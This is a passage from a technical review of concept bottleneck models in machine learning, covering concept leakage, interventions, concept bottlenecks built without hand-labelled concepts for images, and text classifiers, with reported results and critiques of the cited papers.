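They then made a class-level version, in which each type of hand always had the same three cards. Every straight flush, for example, consisted of the two, three and four of hearts. For most concepts, only a small share of the relevance now fell on the right card. The two and four of hearts always appeared together, so training did not require the encoder to distinguish them. It did learn to locate the four of clubs, which appeared in two different hands. Yet concept accuracy was 99.99%, slightly higher than with image-by-image labels, so checking concept accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

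Playing cards are an easy case, because they don't overlap and each has its own symbols. Furby and colleagues also used chest x-rays in which radiologists had outlined the relevant areas. Models trained with image-by-image labels produced saliency maps that differed between concepts and often highlighted reasonable areas, while those trained with class-level labels highlighted much the same area for every concept. But the highest average share of relevance inside the outlines was just under 40%, and for some concepts the class-level models did better. The class-level datasets also contained far fewer images, so the labels may not explain all of the difference. Furby and colleagues attribute their good results to accurate labels and varied combinations of concepts, not simply to labelling each image.

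They also measured inter-concept leakage with the Oracle Impurity Score. This score uses small networks to predict every concept from each learned concept value, then repeats the test with the true labels and compares the results. A score of 0 means the learned values are exactly as informative about the other concepts as the true labels are. The class-level card models scored 0.26, and the others scored 0.19 and 0.21. The score also rises when learned values contain too little information about other concepts, so it doesn't measure only leakage.

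### A penalty for everything except the concept

A bottleneck model's prediction relies on the input "entirely through the bottleneck", as Koh and colleagues wrote, but Almudévar and colleagues argue that nothing in the training limits what information passes through it. The concept loss only requires each unit to contain enough information to predict its concept, so a unit that encoded the entire input photograph would also meet this requirement.

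Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds a penalty for the rest. For each training image x, with label y, concept labels cⱼ and concept units zⱼ, it maximises

log q(y | z) + β Σⱼ log q(cⱼ | zⱼ) − γ Σⱼ KL(p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ))

The first two terms reward correct labels and concepts. The third compares the unit's distribution given the image with its distribution given only the concept label. If the two distributions are the same, the unit contains no information about the image beyond the concept. This term acts as an information bottleneck, and γ controls how strict it is.

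For a yes-or-no concept, the encoder outputs an average value m for the unit and adds random noise with variance 1. The KL penalty is then ½(m − t)², where the target t is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. In the opening example, the probabilities of 0.91 for ravens and 0.97 for crows correspond to raw scores of about 2.3 and 3.5. The penalty pulls both scores towards 3, and the noise makes any remaining difference harder to use.

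Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage by withholding some properties of the images and testing how much the concept units revealed about them beyond what the concept labels did. The table gives leakage as a percentage of the original uncertainty about the withheld properties, followed by task accuracy. Shapes3D contains simple computer-generated scenes, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object.

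| Model | Shapes3D leakage / accuracy | CIFAR-10 leakage / accuracy | CUB leakage / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 18.1 / 100.0 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 |
| CEM | 15.8 / 100.0 | 27.2 / 73.1 | 3.9 / 77.5 |
| Minimal, low γ | 2.5 / 100.0 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 3.4 / 78.3 |
| Minimal, high γ | 0.0 / 30.1 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 |

The penalty worked well on the synthetic scenes but hardly reduced leakage on CIFAR-10, even at its strictest setting. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is hard to remove completely when images vary a lot. Concept accuracy stayed nearly the same, falling on CUB from 96.3% for the ordinary bottleneck to 95.8% at high γ.

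The Shapes3D results also show a gap in the measure. The task was to name an object's shape, and the concepts contain little information about shape, as the 30.1% accuracy at high γ suggests. At low γ the model still reached 100%, so its concept units must have contained the shape. The leakage score of 2.5 did not reflect this because it covered only the withheld colours of the floor and walls.

On CIFAR-10 and CUB, interventions helped most in models trained with the penalty at low or medium γ, while the ordinary bottleneck's error sometimes rose as the experimenters corrected more concepts.

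### The case for some leakage

Almudévar and colleagues see the lower accuracy as a sign that the model relies less on hidden information, not as a defect. Espinosa Zarlenga disagrees because real concept lists are usually incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. He proposes that leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. Each representation Ĉᵢ consists of the part C̄ᵢ that an intervention changes and a remainder Rᵢ, and R denotes all the remainders together.

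- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders contain everything in the image X that helps predict the label and isn't in the concepts.
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where −i means all concepts except i. What a concept adds to the prediction is in the part that the user can change.

The raven and crow example fails because the useful extra information is in the same number that the birdwatcher overwrites. In a hybrid bottleneck, it can sit in the unlabelled units and survive the correction. But hybrid models have often ignored corrections, so Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

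L_int = average label loss after replacing every concept with its true value

He proves that minimising L_int maximises sufficiency if the corrected part contains only the concept and the label predictor is flexible enough. His explanation for why it should also improve localisation is only a hypothesis. He suggests that because the label predictor receives the correct value of "black wings" in a fixed place during training, using that value is simpler than learning to encode the wings again somewhere else.

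In his main test, the models had labels for only 22 of the 112 CUB concepts. An independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds, while a hybrid model with 500 unlabelled units and a strong L_int term identified 73.3%. The hybrid predicted the concepts about as well as the independent model, and it improved when the experimenters corrected its concept predictions.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, compared with 4.5 for two independent models trained from different random starts. Given this overlap, he asks why anyone should call only the independent model interpretable.

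One answer is that 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The unlabelled units must matter a great deal, since accuracy rose by almost 26 points when the model had them. He also argues that no model, leaky or not, can fully explain its predictions if its concepts are incomplete. This seems mistaken for a hard bottleneck, because its concept values fully determine its answer, even when the answer is wrong. They just can't fully explain the bird's true species. The hybrid model is more accurate, but part of the reason for its answer is not in the list the user sees.

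### Corrections that make the answer worse

L_int covers only the case where a user corrects every concept. In practice, users correct a few, and this can make the prediction worse. Suppose a species is recognisable because its wings and tail have the same colour. If a model wrongly predicts that both are black when both are white, it still gets the species right. Correcting only the wings makes the colours differ, so the model gets the species wrong until the user corrects the tail too.

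Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) call a set of corrections harmful if it raises the average label loss. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, they prove that corrections can be harmful even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. The two conditions describe what information the representations contain, but they don't determine how the label predictor responds when a corrected concept is combined with a remainder that appeared in training only with the uncorrected value.

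Espinosa Zarlenga's earlier paper had already said that benign leakage alone can't guarantee useful corrections, because their usefulness also depends on the label predictor, so the proof contradicts that paper less than it might seem to. The experiments challenge it more, since they test the L_int term that was supposed to train the label predictor properly.

Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on 80 sets of 50 CUB concepts, this time with image-by-image labels, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With L_int, correcting all the concepts helped on average, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through at least one harmful state.

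They therefore added a second term, L_mono, which penalises any single correction that increases the label loss:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

With both terms, the share of orders with a harmful state fell to 51.4%. Task accuracy hardly changed, at 78.1% compared with 78.2% for L_int alone.

These percentages overstate the problem, because each order passes through 49 partly corrected states and even a tiny increase in loss in one of them counts as harmful. With L_int alone, the largest increase along the way averaged 0.0054, about a quarter of the harm that full correction caused in models trained without either term (0.0198). Adding L_mono reduced this average to 0.0004. Harm was also greater when the concept list left out more of what determines the species, which is when leakage is most useful.

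### Leakage poisoning

Even correcting every concept may not help when an image is unlike the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues named this problem in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025). It can arise in a concept embedding model. Suppose the active vector for "black wings" is close to (2, 0) in ordinary photographs of crows, but thick fog changes it to (0.3, 4). A birdwatcher who correctly sets the concept's probability to 1 still gives the label predictor the fog-altered vector, which is unlike anything it received in training.

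In defending leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that it can severely weaken interventions under such shifts. He treats these safety concerns as legitimate but sets them aside, mainly because shortcuts are a problem for neural networks in general. That argument is less convincing for leakage poisoning, because a hard bottleneck without a side channel avoids the problem. Once a user corrects every concept, the label predictor receives the same values it would for a correctly read, clear photograph, so the fog can no longer affect the answer.

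## Concept bottlenecks without hand-labelled concepts

The bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues need concept labels for every training image. These labels are slow and expensive to collect, especially for a dataset as large as ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 classes. Researchers avoid this work in two ways. Some prompt a language model to list the concepts that matter for each class, then use a second model, trained on images and text, to identify which images show them. Others extract concepts from a trained network with methods such as CRAFT or sparse autoencoders, and use those concepts as the bottleneck.

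Neither approach relies on people to label photographs with concepts such as "black wings", so researchers need another way to establish that a unit with that name detects black wings.

### Label-free CBM

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) start with a trained image network, called the backbone, and leave it unchanged. They add a concept layer and a new label predictor on top of its features.

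The concept list comes from the language model GPT-3. For each class, the researchers asked GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising it, things often seen around it, and broader categories that include it. For the CUB bird dataset, they asked only for the important features. GPT-3's answers for scuba divers included a wet suit, flippers and a diving tank.

The raw lists are repetitive, so five filters shorten them. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the filters cut 177 concepts to 142:

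- Long phrases. Anything over 30 characters goes, such as "white spots on the fur (in some cases)". This removed 3 concepts.
- Class names in disguise. A concept goes if its text embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.85 with the name of a class. This removed 10, including "a cat", which would explain nothing about a cat.
- Duplicates. The limit here is a similarity of 0.9 with another concept. "The ocean" went because "the sea" was already on the list, along with 9 others.
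- Concepts missing from the photographs. If CLIP gives low scores even to the five training images that match a concept best, the concept goes. This removed 7, including "a mechanic".
- Concepts that the new layer fails to learn in the next step. This removed 5, including "a coffee mug".

The filters hardly affect accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the model scored 86.3% with all of them and 86.6% with none. But without them, the three largest weights for the class "automobile" were on the concepts "cars", "car" and "a car". That explanation is useless even though accuracy didn't fall, so accuracy can't show whether a concept list is good.

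The next step gives each concept a unit, whose output is a weighted sum of the backbone's features. Training adjusts the weights until the unit is most active on the images that CLIP matches most closely to the concept's text. This is CLIP-Dissect in reverse, since CLIP-Dissect looks for a word that fits an existing neuron. If q lists the unit's outputs on all the training images and p lists CLIP's scores for the same images, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, training maximises

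cos(q³, p³)

where the cube applies to each entry. Cubing makes the strongest matches count most. An image that is three standard deviations above average in both lists adds 729 times as much to the sum behind the cosine as an image that is one standard deviation above average in both. Oikarinen and colleagues drop any unit whose agreement with CLIP is below 0.45 on validation images.

Finally, they train a linear label predictor with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero, leaving 25 to 35 per class. These are the resulting accuracies, in per cent:

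| Model | CUB | ImageNet | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone with its ordinary final layer | 76.7 | 76.1 | 48.6 |
| Backbone with a sparse final layer | 76.0 | 74.4 | 38.5 |
| Label-free CBM | 74.3 | 72.0 | 43.7 |
| Label-free CBM without the sparsity penalty | 74.3 | 74.1 | 48.3 |

Oikarinen and colleagues' model was 2.4 points less accurate than the unrestricted backbone on CUB and 4.2 points less accurate on ImageNet. About half of the ImageNet loss comes from the sparse final layer rather than the concepts. They say that their model does about as well as a sparse version of the backbone, and conclude that the bottleneck does not reduce accuracy. This overstates the ImageNet result, where the sparse backbone was 2.4 points better, but on Places365 the bottleneck model was 5.2 points better. They also believe this was the first bottleneck model to work at ImageNet's scale.

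The CUB figure comes from a backbone already trained to classify the 200 species, so its features separate them before the concept layer is applied. The concept layer only has to preserve that separation.

GPT-3's answers vary from run to run. Generating the ImageNet list again changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points, but the explanations for the same photographs used different concepts with different weights. Each explanation can accurately describe its own model, but a user shouldn't take either list as the set of concepts ImageNet requires.

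Each unit's target and the test of whether the unit matches it both come from CLIP, so the 0.45 cut-off can't detect CLIP's consistent mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore asked Mechanical Turk workers to look at the ten images that activated a unit most and rate how well its name described them, from 1 to 5. Three workers rated each of the 4,505 units in the ImageNet model, and the average was 3.91, compared with 3.65 for ordinary ResNet-50 neurons that had been named using CLIP-Dissect. Four of the researchers repeated the exercise on a sample without knowing which model each unit came from, and their averages were lower, at 3.66 and 3.30 respectively.

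Workers disagreed with the name in 13.5% of the ratings. More importantly, the ten images that activate a unit most are little evidence of how it behaves on others, an objection Kopf and colleagues raised about such studies. Even if all ten match the unit's name, the unit can also respond to unrelated objects. In one ImageNet photograph of a strainer, the unit for "a hat" was strongly active and the model predicted "poke bonnet". Setting that unit to zero corrected the prediction.

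### Post-hoc CBM and LaBo

Post-hoc CBM, by Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, also keeps a trained backbone and trains only a new final layer. Its concepts are fixed directions in the backbone's activation space. These are either TCAV's concept activation vectors, which still require labelled example pictures, or CLIP's embeddings of the concepts' names, which only work if the backbone is CLIP's own image network. With the experts' concept list, the method reached 59.6% accuracy on CUB, 17 points below the backbone. A hybrid version recovers the lost accuracy by adding a side channel, a second predictor that takes the backbone's features directly as input. Post-hoc CBM also took concepts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. When Oikarinen and colleagues tried ConceptNet in their own model, accuracy on CUB fell to 2.2%, because the database has nothing useful on species such as the groove-billed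 ani.

In LaBo ("Language in a Bottle"), by Yang and colleagues, a language model proposes many concepts, and submodular optimisation picks a subset, counting a concept for less the more it repeats those already chosen. CLIP's scores for the selected concepts go straight to the label predictor, so LaBo has no concept layer to train. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) list LaBo's accuracy as 66.8% on CUB and 72.1% on ImageNet. They also found that LaBo's bird concepts can include facts about where a species breeds. CLIP will score such a phrase against any photograph, even though the photograph can't show where the species breeds, so the score must reflect something else, perhaps the species itself.

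### Why random words can work

The meaning of the words may matter less than it seems if CLIP scores for properties that can't be seen in an image help a classifier. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, tested this on CUB by replacing GPT-3's attributes with strings of one to five random English words. The random strings gave the same accuracy as the attributes with 512 concepts, but their accuracy dropped sharply with 64.

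Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, give a mathematical explanation. Suppose the backbone describes each image by d features, and a concept layer computes k weighted sums of them with completely random weights. Take any linear score built directly on the features, with weight vector w. The best linear score built on the k random concepts approximates it with an expected squared error of at most

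λ (1 − k/d) |w|² if k is less than d, and 0 otherwise

where λ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. With 512 features, 64 random concepts leave a limit of 87.5% of λ|w|², 256 concepts leave half, and 512 leave nothing. The reason is simple. Each concept value is one equation about the features, and 512 independent equations determine 512 unknowns. The label predictor can then undo the concept layer and work as if it weren't there.

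CLIP turns any text into a direction and scores an image by its alignment with that direction, so random words are similar to random weights, though not quite the same. The theorem is also relevant to the Label-free results. That model had more concepts (4,505 for ImageNet and 2,202 for Places365) than its backbone had features (2,048). Unless training made many of the concept units redundant, a predictor free to use all of them could reproduce almost any linear classifier on the backbone. The good accuracy of the version without a sparsity penalty is therefore no evidence that its concepts mean anything.

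### VLG-CBM: an object detector and five concepts per class

Srivastava and colleagues respond by limiting how many concepts each class may use. They define the number of effective concepts (NEC) as the average number of non-zero weights per class in the label predictor. They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, which also keeps the concepts for each class few enough for a person to read. To reach this target, they gradually relax the sparsity penalty until the predictor has about the right number of non-zero weights, then remove the smallest excess weights.

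Their own model, VLG-CBM, also changes where the concept labels come from. A language model lists candidate concepts for each class, as in Label-free CBM. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from text descriptions, searches every training photograph for the concepts on its class's list and draws a box around each one it finds. A concept counts as present if the detector's confidence is above a threshold, and VLG-CBM discards concepts that never get a box. This removes phrases such as "loud music", which Label-free CBM had kept. The concept layer trains on the resulting yes-or-no labels. Sometimes the photograph is cropped to a single box, and only that box's concept is marked as present.

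The table gives accuracy in per cent at an NEC of 5. The first two columns use CLIP's image network as the backbone. The last two use a network already trained on the same dataset.

| Concepts | CUB, CLIP | ImageNet, CLIP | CUB, trained on CUB | ImageNet, trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 25.4 | 18.0 | 68.9 | 41.5 |
| Label-free CBM | 31.4 | 52.9 | 53.5 | 60.3 |
| LaBo | 42.0 | 24.3 | – | – |
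| VLG-CBM | 60.4 | 59.7 | 75.8 | 73.2 |

With CLIP as the backbone, random concepts perform poorly under the NEC limit, and VLG-CBM is far more accurate. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that accuracy at an NEC of 5 reflects the meaning of the concepts.

The third column contradicts that. With five weights per species, random concepts identified 68.9% of the birds, 15 points more than Label-free CBM and only 7 points fewer than VLG-CBM. This is probably because a backbone trained on CUB already groups photographs by species. The predictor can pick from 512 random directions the few in which a given species stands out, and five are nearly enough to identify it. A small NEC limits how much information reaches each class score, but it can't remove species information that the backbone has already put into every direction.

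The measure also penalizes models that use the same attributes for every class. Yan and colleagues responded to their random-word result by searching for a small set of attributes shared by all classes, with a predictor that uses every attribute for every class. At an NEC of 5, this model has only five attributes in total to distinguish 200 species. Its accuracy on CUB was 3.6%, and few lists of five attributes could do much better.

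The case is stronger for limiting weights during training, rather than displaying only the largest ones afterwards. Srivastava and colleagues took models trained on CUB and deleted all but the five largest weights for each class. This changed 49% of Label-free CBM's answers and 81% of LaBo's. Someone who saw only the top five concepts for those models would have missed much of what decided the answer. VLG-CBM changed only 0.1% of its answers, as expected, since it had only about five weights per class to begin with.

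An object detector is more reliable for identifying a "black beak" than a similarity score for the whole photograph, because it has to locate the beak. But VLG-CBM uses the detector to look only for concepts on the list for the photograph's true class. If the language model lists a black beak for crows but not for ravens, the detector never searches a raven for one, and the training data record the concept as absent from every raven. The best way to predict that label is then to recognise crows. Labelling errors like this would raise accuracy at a small NEC while making the concept names less true, but the paper does not measure how often they happen.

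### Extracted concepts as the bottleneck

A list written by GPT-3 may also contain concepts that the backbone never learned. Extracting the concepts from the backbone avoids this problem. It also combines concept extraction with concept bottleneck models, because the extracted concepts become the bottleneck through which a new model predicts.

Discover-then-Name (2024), by Rao and colleagues, reverses the order of Label-free CBM by learning concepts before naming them. A sparse autoencoder first learns a dictionary of directions from CLIP's image features, independently of any particular task. Each direction is then named after the nearest text in CLIP's embedding space, chosen from a large vocabulary, and a linear classifier learns to predict labels from the activations. The same dictionary can be used for many datasets. Cagliyan and colleagues object that the names depend on the vocabulary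 and can be brittle or too generic. Every direction gets a name, even if nothing in the vocabulary fits it well. For example, a direction that responds to pale bars across a dark wing might be named "wing" or "stripes" if the vocabulary has no phrase for that pattern.

*Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur et al., 2025) uses CRAFT's non-negative factorisation instead of an autoencoder. A concept's value is the cosine similarity between the image's features and the concept's direction. A selection step subtracts a learned offset from each value, keeps the k highest and sets the rest to zero before passing them to the linear predictor.

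Schrodi and colleagues introduced this step because measures such as NEC don't capture how many concepts a prediction uses in total. A class may use only five concepts, but different classes use different ones, so comparing all the classes can involve thousands. They count a concept as active for an image if its value isn't zero and at least one class gives it a weight. Even at an NEC of 5, Label-free CBM averaged 4,238 active concepts per image on ImageNet and VLG-CBM averaged 3,019. Their own model averaged 42 of the 3,000 available. On CUB the reduction was smaller, to about a third of the available concepts.

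This count probably overstates how much a reader has to examine. Explaining why VLG-CBM predicted "tiger" rather than "lion" takes only the concepts with weights for those two classes, or about ten. Few people would ask for the long explanation of why it did not predict any of the other 998 classes.

The model was accurate as well. These are percentages of correct answers for versions that share a backbone:

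| Model | ImageNet | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 80.9 | 76.7 | 53.7 |
| Label-free CBM | 78.1 | 74.4 | 50.7 |
| VLG-CBM | 78.8 | 75.4 | 51.7 |
| Extracted concepts, all active | 79.8 | 75.2 | 52.4 |
| Extracted concepts, selected per image | 79.3 | 75.0 | 51.2 |

The bottleneck models differed only slightly, and VLG-CBM beat the selective model on two of the three datasets. The selection step lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.2 points, but it helped with the random-word problem, because accuracy fell quickly with random concepts as k became smaller, but not with the extracted ones.

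Schrodi and colleagues tested some concepts by editing photographs. When they removed the blade from a picture of a chainsaw, the value of the concept that seemed to represent saw blades fell from about 0.5 to 0.25. This is direct evidence of what the concept detects, though it covers only a handful of examples. Few of the methods here have similar evidence.

The concepts have no names, only example crops. GPT-4o, a model that accepts images, described most of them well but many poorly, especially abstract concepts and those that aren't objects, so the researchers corrected these descriptions or wrote their own. In a user study, people strongly preferred the explanations to those of Label-free CBM. To make the two comparable, the researchers used another image-and-text network to add words to their own concepts and pictures to Label-free CBM's, so participants were partly judging that network's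 choices. Participants also judged whether the explanations were easy to understand, which doesn't show that they were correct.

### AnyBottle

A concept list short enough for a person to check would make naming less of a problem. AnyBottle, from Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, starts from the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder and keeps only the concepts a task needs. A small black-box classifier, the teacher, first learns the task from the same backbone's features. AnyBottle then builds its concept set one at a time:

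1. It predicts the teacher's outputs as well as possible with a weighted sum of the concepts chosen so far, and takes the images where the remaining error is largest.
2. In those images it finds regions that matter to the teacher but not to the current concept model. Concepts that are active in these blind spots become candidates.
3. It adds the candidate whose activations best match the remaining error, and repeats until the accuracy stops improving or comes close enough to the teacher's.

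In one task with ten easily distinguished classes, the eleventh round added a concept for toothed chains, which helped the model recognize chainsaws, and the fifteenth added one for small spheres, which helped it recognize golf balls.

The final predictor is trained with nested dropout. At each training step, it receives only the first k concepts in order of discovery, with k chosen at random. It therefore learns to predict from any number of concepts, and can stop adding them once it is confident enough. It needed two concepts to reach 90% confidence on a photograph of a gorilla, and 14 to reach 95% on one of a polar bear.

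The next table compares AnyBottle with a version that picks concepts from the dictionary at random. The gap is the bottleneck's accuracy minus the teacher's, in percentage points.

| Dataset | AnyBottle: concepts | AnyBottle: gap | Random choice: concepts | Random choice: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 easy classes | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
| 10 dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
| 15 machines | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
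| 20 animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
| 102 flowers | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| 7 skin lesions | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |

On the first five datasets, choosing concepts at random was about as accurate on average as careful selection but needed more than twice as many concepts, so careful selection mostly shortens the list. It made a large difference to accuracy only on the skin lesions, where the list was not short. Discover-then-Name came closer to its own teacher on the skin lesions than AnyBottle did, but it used roughly ten times as many concepts.

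Stammer and colleagues report that AnyBottle needed fewer concepts than four earlier methods, including Label-free CBM and Discover-then-Name, on all but one dataset. The tasks have at most 102 classes, so it is not yet known how many concepts AnyBottle would need for ImageNet. The researchers also disclose that AI agents wrote and ran code for AnyBottle and the methods it was compared with, and that they did not systematically test all of it, which is a reason to want an independent replication.

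With only a few dozen concepts to name, a more resource-intensive method becomes practical. Stammer and colleagues use MAIA, a language-model agent that can test a hypothesis about a unit by generating and editing images before it settles on a description. For example, it might change an object's colour while keeping its shape. This is closer to an experiment than finding the nearest text. MAIA still named one concept "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet" when the concept was also active on what looked like chainsaw handles. The researchers noticed because they looked at the images. They recommend that a person check every name and leave a systematic test of MAIA's names to future work.

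A correctly named concept can also be a bad basis for a prediction. AnyBottle picks concepts that reproduce the teacher's answers, so if the teacher recognises golf balls by the grass, the bottleneck will probably contain grass. Stammer and colleagues accept this, but argue that a shortcut is easier to find in a short list of concepts.

### Captions as the bottleneck

Cagliyan and colleagues use no concept list. Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images and writes text, writes five captions for each photograph. A program deletes the names of classes and broader groups, so that words like "crow" don't appear in the captions. RoBERTa, a language network, then learns to predict the class from the captions alone, and the model averages its scores over the five captions.

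The caption-based model reached 76.9% accuracy on CUB and 73.9% on ImageNet, where it used a larger captioning model and three captions. The paper's table lists VLG-CBM at 68.0% and 65.7%, but those figures come from another paper, and the methods use different image networks. Two recent bottleneck models with stronger networks reached 84.3% and 86.7% on CUB. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, the caption-based model scored 84.2%, at least 10 points below every other method listed. Perhaps the captions left out details that distinguish similar flowers.

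The method extracts concepts only after training. It looks for phrases in the captions that affect RoBERTa's score, deletes each one to measure how much the true class's score falls, and groups phrases with similar meanings. When Cagliyan and colleagues gave VLG-CBM these phrases in place of its usual list, its accuracy on CUB at an NEC of 5 rose from 75.8% to 76.3%. The small change fits the pattern that accuracy depends little on who wrote the list.

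They describe the design as free of leakage by construction. No pixels reach the classifier, and the classifier can't influence the captions, because the captioning model never trains on the task. But a captioning model that recognises a crow may write "black wings" even when a branch hides them, and deleting the word "crow" leaves that phrase in the caption. The phrase would then carry information about the species that nobody could see in the photograph. The predictor is also a large network rather than a short list of weights, so the extracted phrases are a post-hoc explanation of it.

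Their tests of the concepts don't settle whether the phrases match the photographs. In one, GPT-3.5 classified 92% of the phrases as associated with their class, compared with 86% of VLG-CBM's concepts, but this only compares text with text. In another, the researchers took the 20 bird species that the model most often got wrong and added the top phrase for the correct species to each caption. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.5%, which shows that RoBERTa responds to the phrase. But the researchers added the phrase whether or not the bird in the photograph had the feature, so the edit would presumably also have worked on photographs that the phrase didn't match.

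## Concept bottlenecks for text and language models

Bottleneck models that take text as input need no captions, but other steps get harder. An object detector can draw a box around a black beak, but a complaint about the service in a restaurant review may run over several sentences or only be implied. Many useful concepts, such as sarcasm, are abstract. A language model may also have to write whole sentences, which depend on far more than a short list of concepts.

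Most of the research concerns text classification, where the output is still a single label.

### Proposing and scoring concepts

The Text Bottleneck Model (2023) asks GPT-4 to propose concepts such as "food quality" and to score each text on them. A linear model then predicts the label from the scores. After each round, GPT-4 reads the texts with the largest prediction errors and proposes more concepts. According to *ClinStructor* (2025), this process is so expensive that the model's inventors tested it only on datasets of about 250 examples.

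Labelling takes many queries because each concept must be checked in each text. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* that labelling DBpedia, a set of 560,000 encyclopaedia entries, with 476 concepts would take about 267 million queries. In *Linearly-Interpretable Concept Embedding Models for Text Analysis* (2024), the language model that encodes the text also marks which concepts are present, so there is no need to train a separate concept predictor. Such labels can be wrong, and Li and Huai (2026) object in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* that earlier methods train on them without accounting for their uncertainty.

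Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues' method, CB-LLM, queries ChatGPT only once per class, for a list of concepts. A sentence-embedding model then turns every concept and every text into a vector, and the dot product of the two vectors is the concept's score for that text. Scoring the largest datasets this way took 1.6 hours, whereas scoring 1,000 texts with a language model took 8.8 hours. A concept layer on top of RoBERTa learns to reproduce the scores, and a sparse linear layer predicts the label.

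Before training, a correction step sets a score to zero if it is negative or if ChatGPT proposed the concept for a different class. These are the accuracies, in per cent, with and without this step:

| Dataset | Classes | RoBERTa, no bottleneck | CB-LLM, original scores | CB-LLM, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 94.6 | 90.1 | 94.1 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 2 | 97.8 | 93.1 | 98.1 |
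| AG News | 4 | 95.1 | 90.1 | 94.5 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 99.3 |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points without the correction and by almost nothing with it. But the correction uses the true label. If a negative review praises the lobster, the correction sets the score for "amazing flavors" to zero, because ChatGPT proposed that concept for positive reviews. The corrected scores therefore reveal the class, and the concept layer can reproduce them well by predicting the class first. VLG-CBM has a similar problem when its detector searches only for concepts on the true class's list.

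However, the concept layer didn't become a pure class detector, since it still gave "amazing flavors" a high value in one negative Yelp review. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues deleted the concept "overpriced", which changed 2,726 predictions from negative to positive. A separate language network classified 79% of those reviews as calling the place overpriced. This is fairly good evidence that the name fits the concept, though it would be stronger if we also knew the percentage for all negative reviews.

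High accuracy in classifying review sentiment is also weak evidence for the concepts, as it was with random words on CUB, because a single number can separate positive from negative reviews.

### Looking for a complete list

Hundreds of concepts are too many to read. In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) look for the shortest list that still suffices. Their method, CT-CBM, starts with a trained classifier and works as follows:

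1. A language model with 9 billion parameters tags each text with topics. Clustering merges similar tags, so "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" both become "supernatural entities".
2. Each concept gets a direction in activation space, which is the average activation of texts with the concept minus the average of texts without it. CT-CBM multiplies the concept's importance to the classifier by how accurately this direction detects it.
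3. The bottleneck starts with high-scoring concepts that together cover at least 99% of the training texts, and grows in rounds.
4. In each round, CT-CBM trains the bottleneck with and without a side channel. Once the version without it performs at least 95% as well as the version with it, the method treats the list as complete and removes the side channel.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for BERT, an older language network, with the number of concepts in brackets.

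| Dataset | BERT, no bottleneck | CB-LLM | CT-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.0 | 90.0 (41) | 90.6 (12) |
| DBpedia | 99.4 | 99.3 (63) | 99.5 (18) |
| Ledgar (contract clauses) | 95.6 | 95.1 (78) | 96.1 (13) |
| Medical Abstracts | 62.7 | 57.9 (57) | 56.7 (15) |
| Movie Genre | 91.7 | 91.4 (68) | 92.7 (14) |

CT-CBM needed far fewer concepts for about the same accuracy. Bhan and colleagues say it also performs well in technical fields, but on Medical Abstracts it lost 6 points with BERT and 2.6 with a larger network, DeBERTa. The stopping rule doesn't prevent such losses, because it compares the bottleneck with a version of itself that has a side channel, not with the original classifier.

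CT-CBM is also reported to detect its concepts more accurately, with an F1 score of 74.5 on AG News compared with 56.0 for CB-LLM. Some of this lead arises because CT-CBM tends to select concepts that are easy to detect, and its average F1 covers only the concepts it selects.

These results also rely on concept labels from an earlier, more computationally intensive procedure that checks every concept against every text. With labels from CT-CBM's own lighter procedure, F1 fell to 52.1 on AG News and from 84.5 to 50.4 on Movie Genre, but task accuracy hardly changed. The two procedures produce different concepts, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, a model that detects its concepts this poorly and classifies just as well is probably using information that the concept names don't describe. Such leakage would also satisfy the stopping rule early and make a short list of concepts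 look complete.

The concepts can at least help diagnose errors. In one AG News example, changing the word "stock" to "man" switched the prediction from business to sport. In the bottleneck, the concept "acronyms/initials" had replaced "financial terms related to money", although it had no obvious connection to the edit.

### Learning concepts without labels

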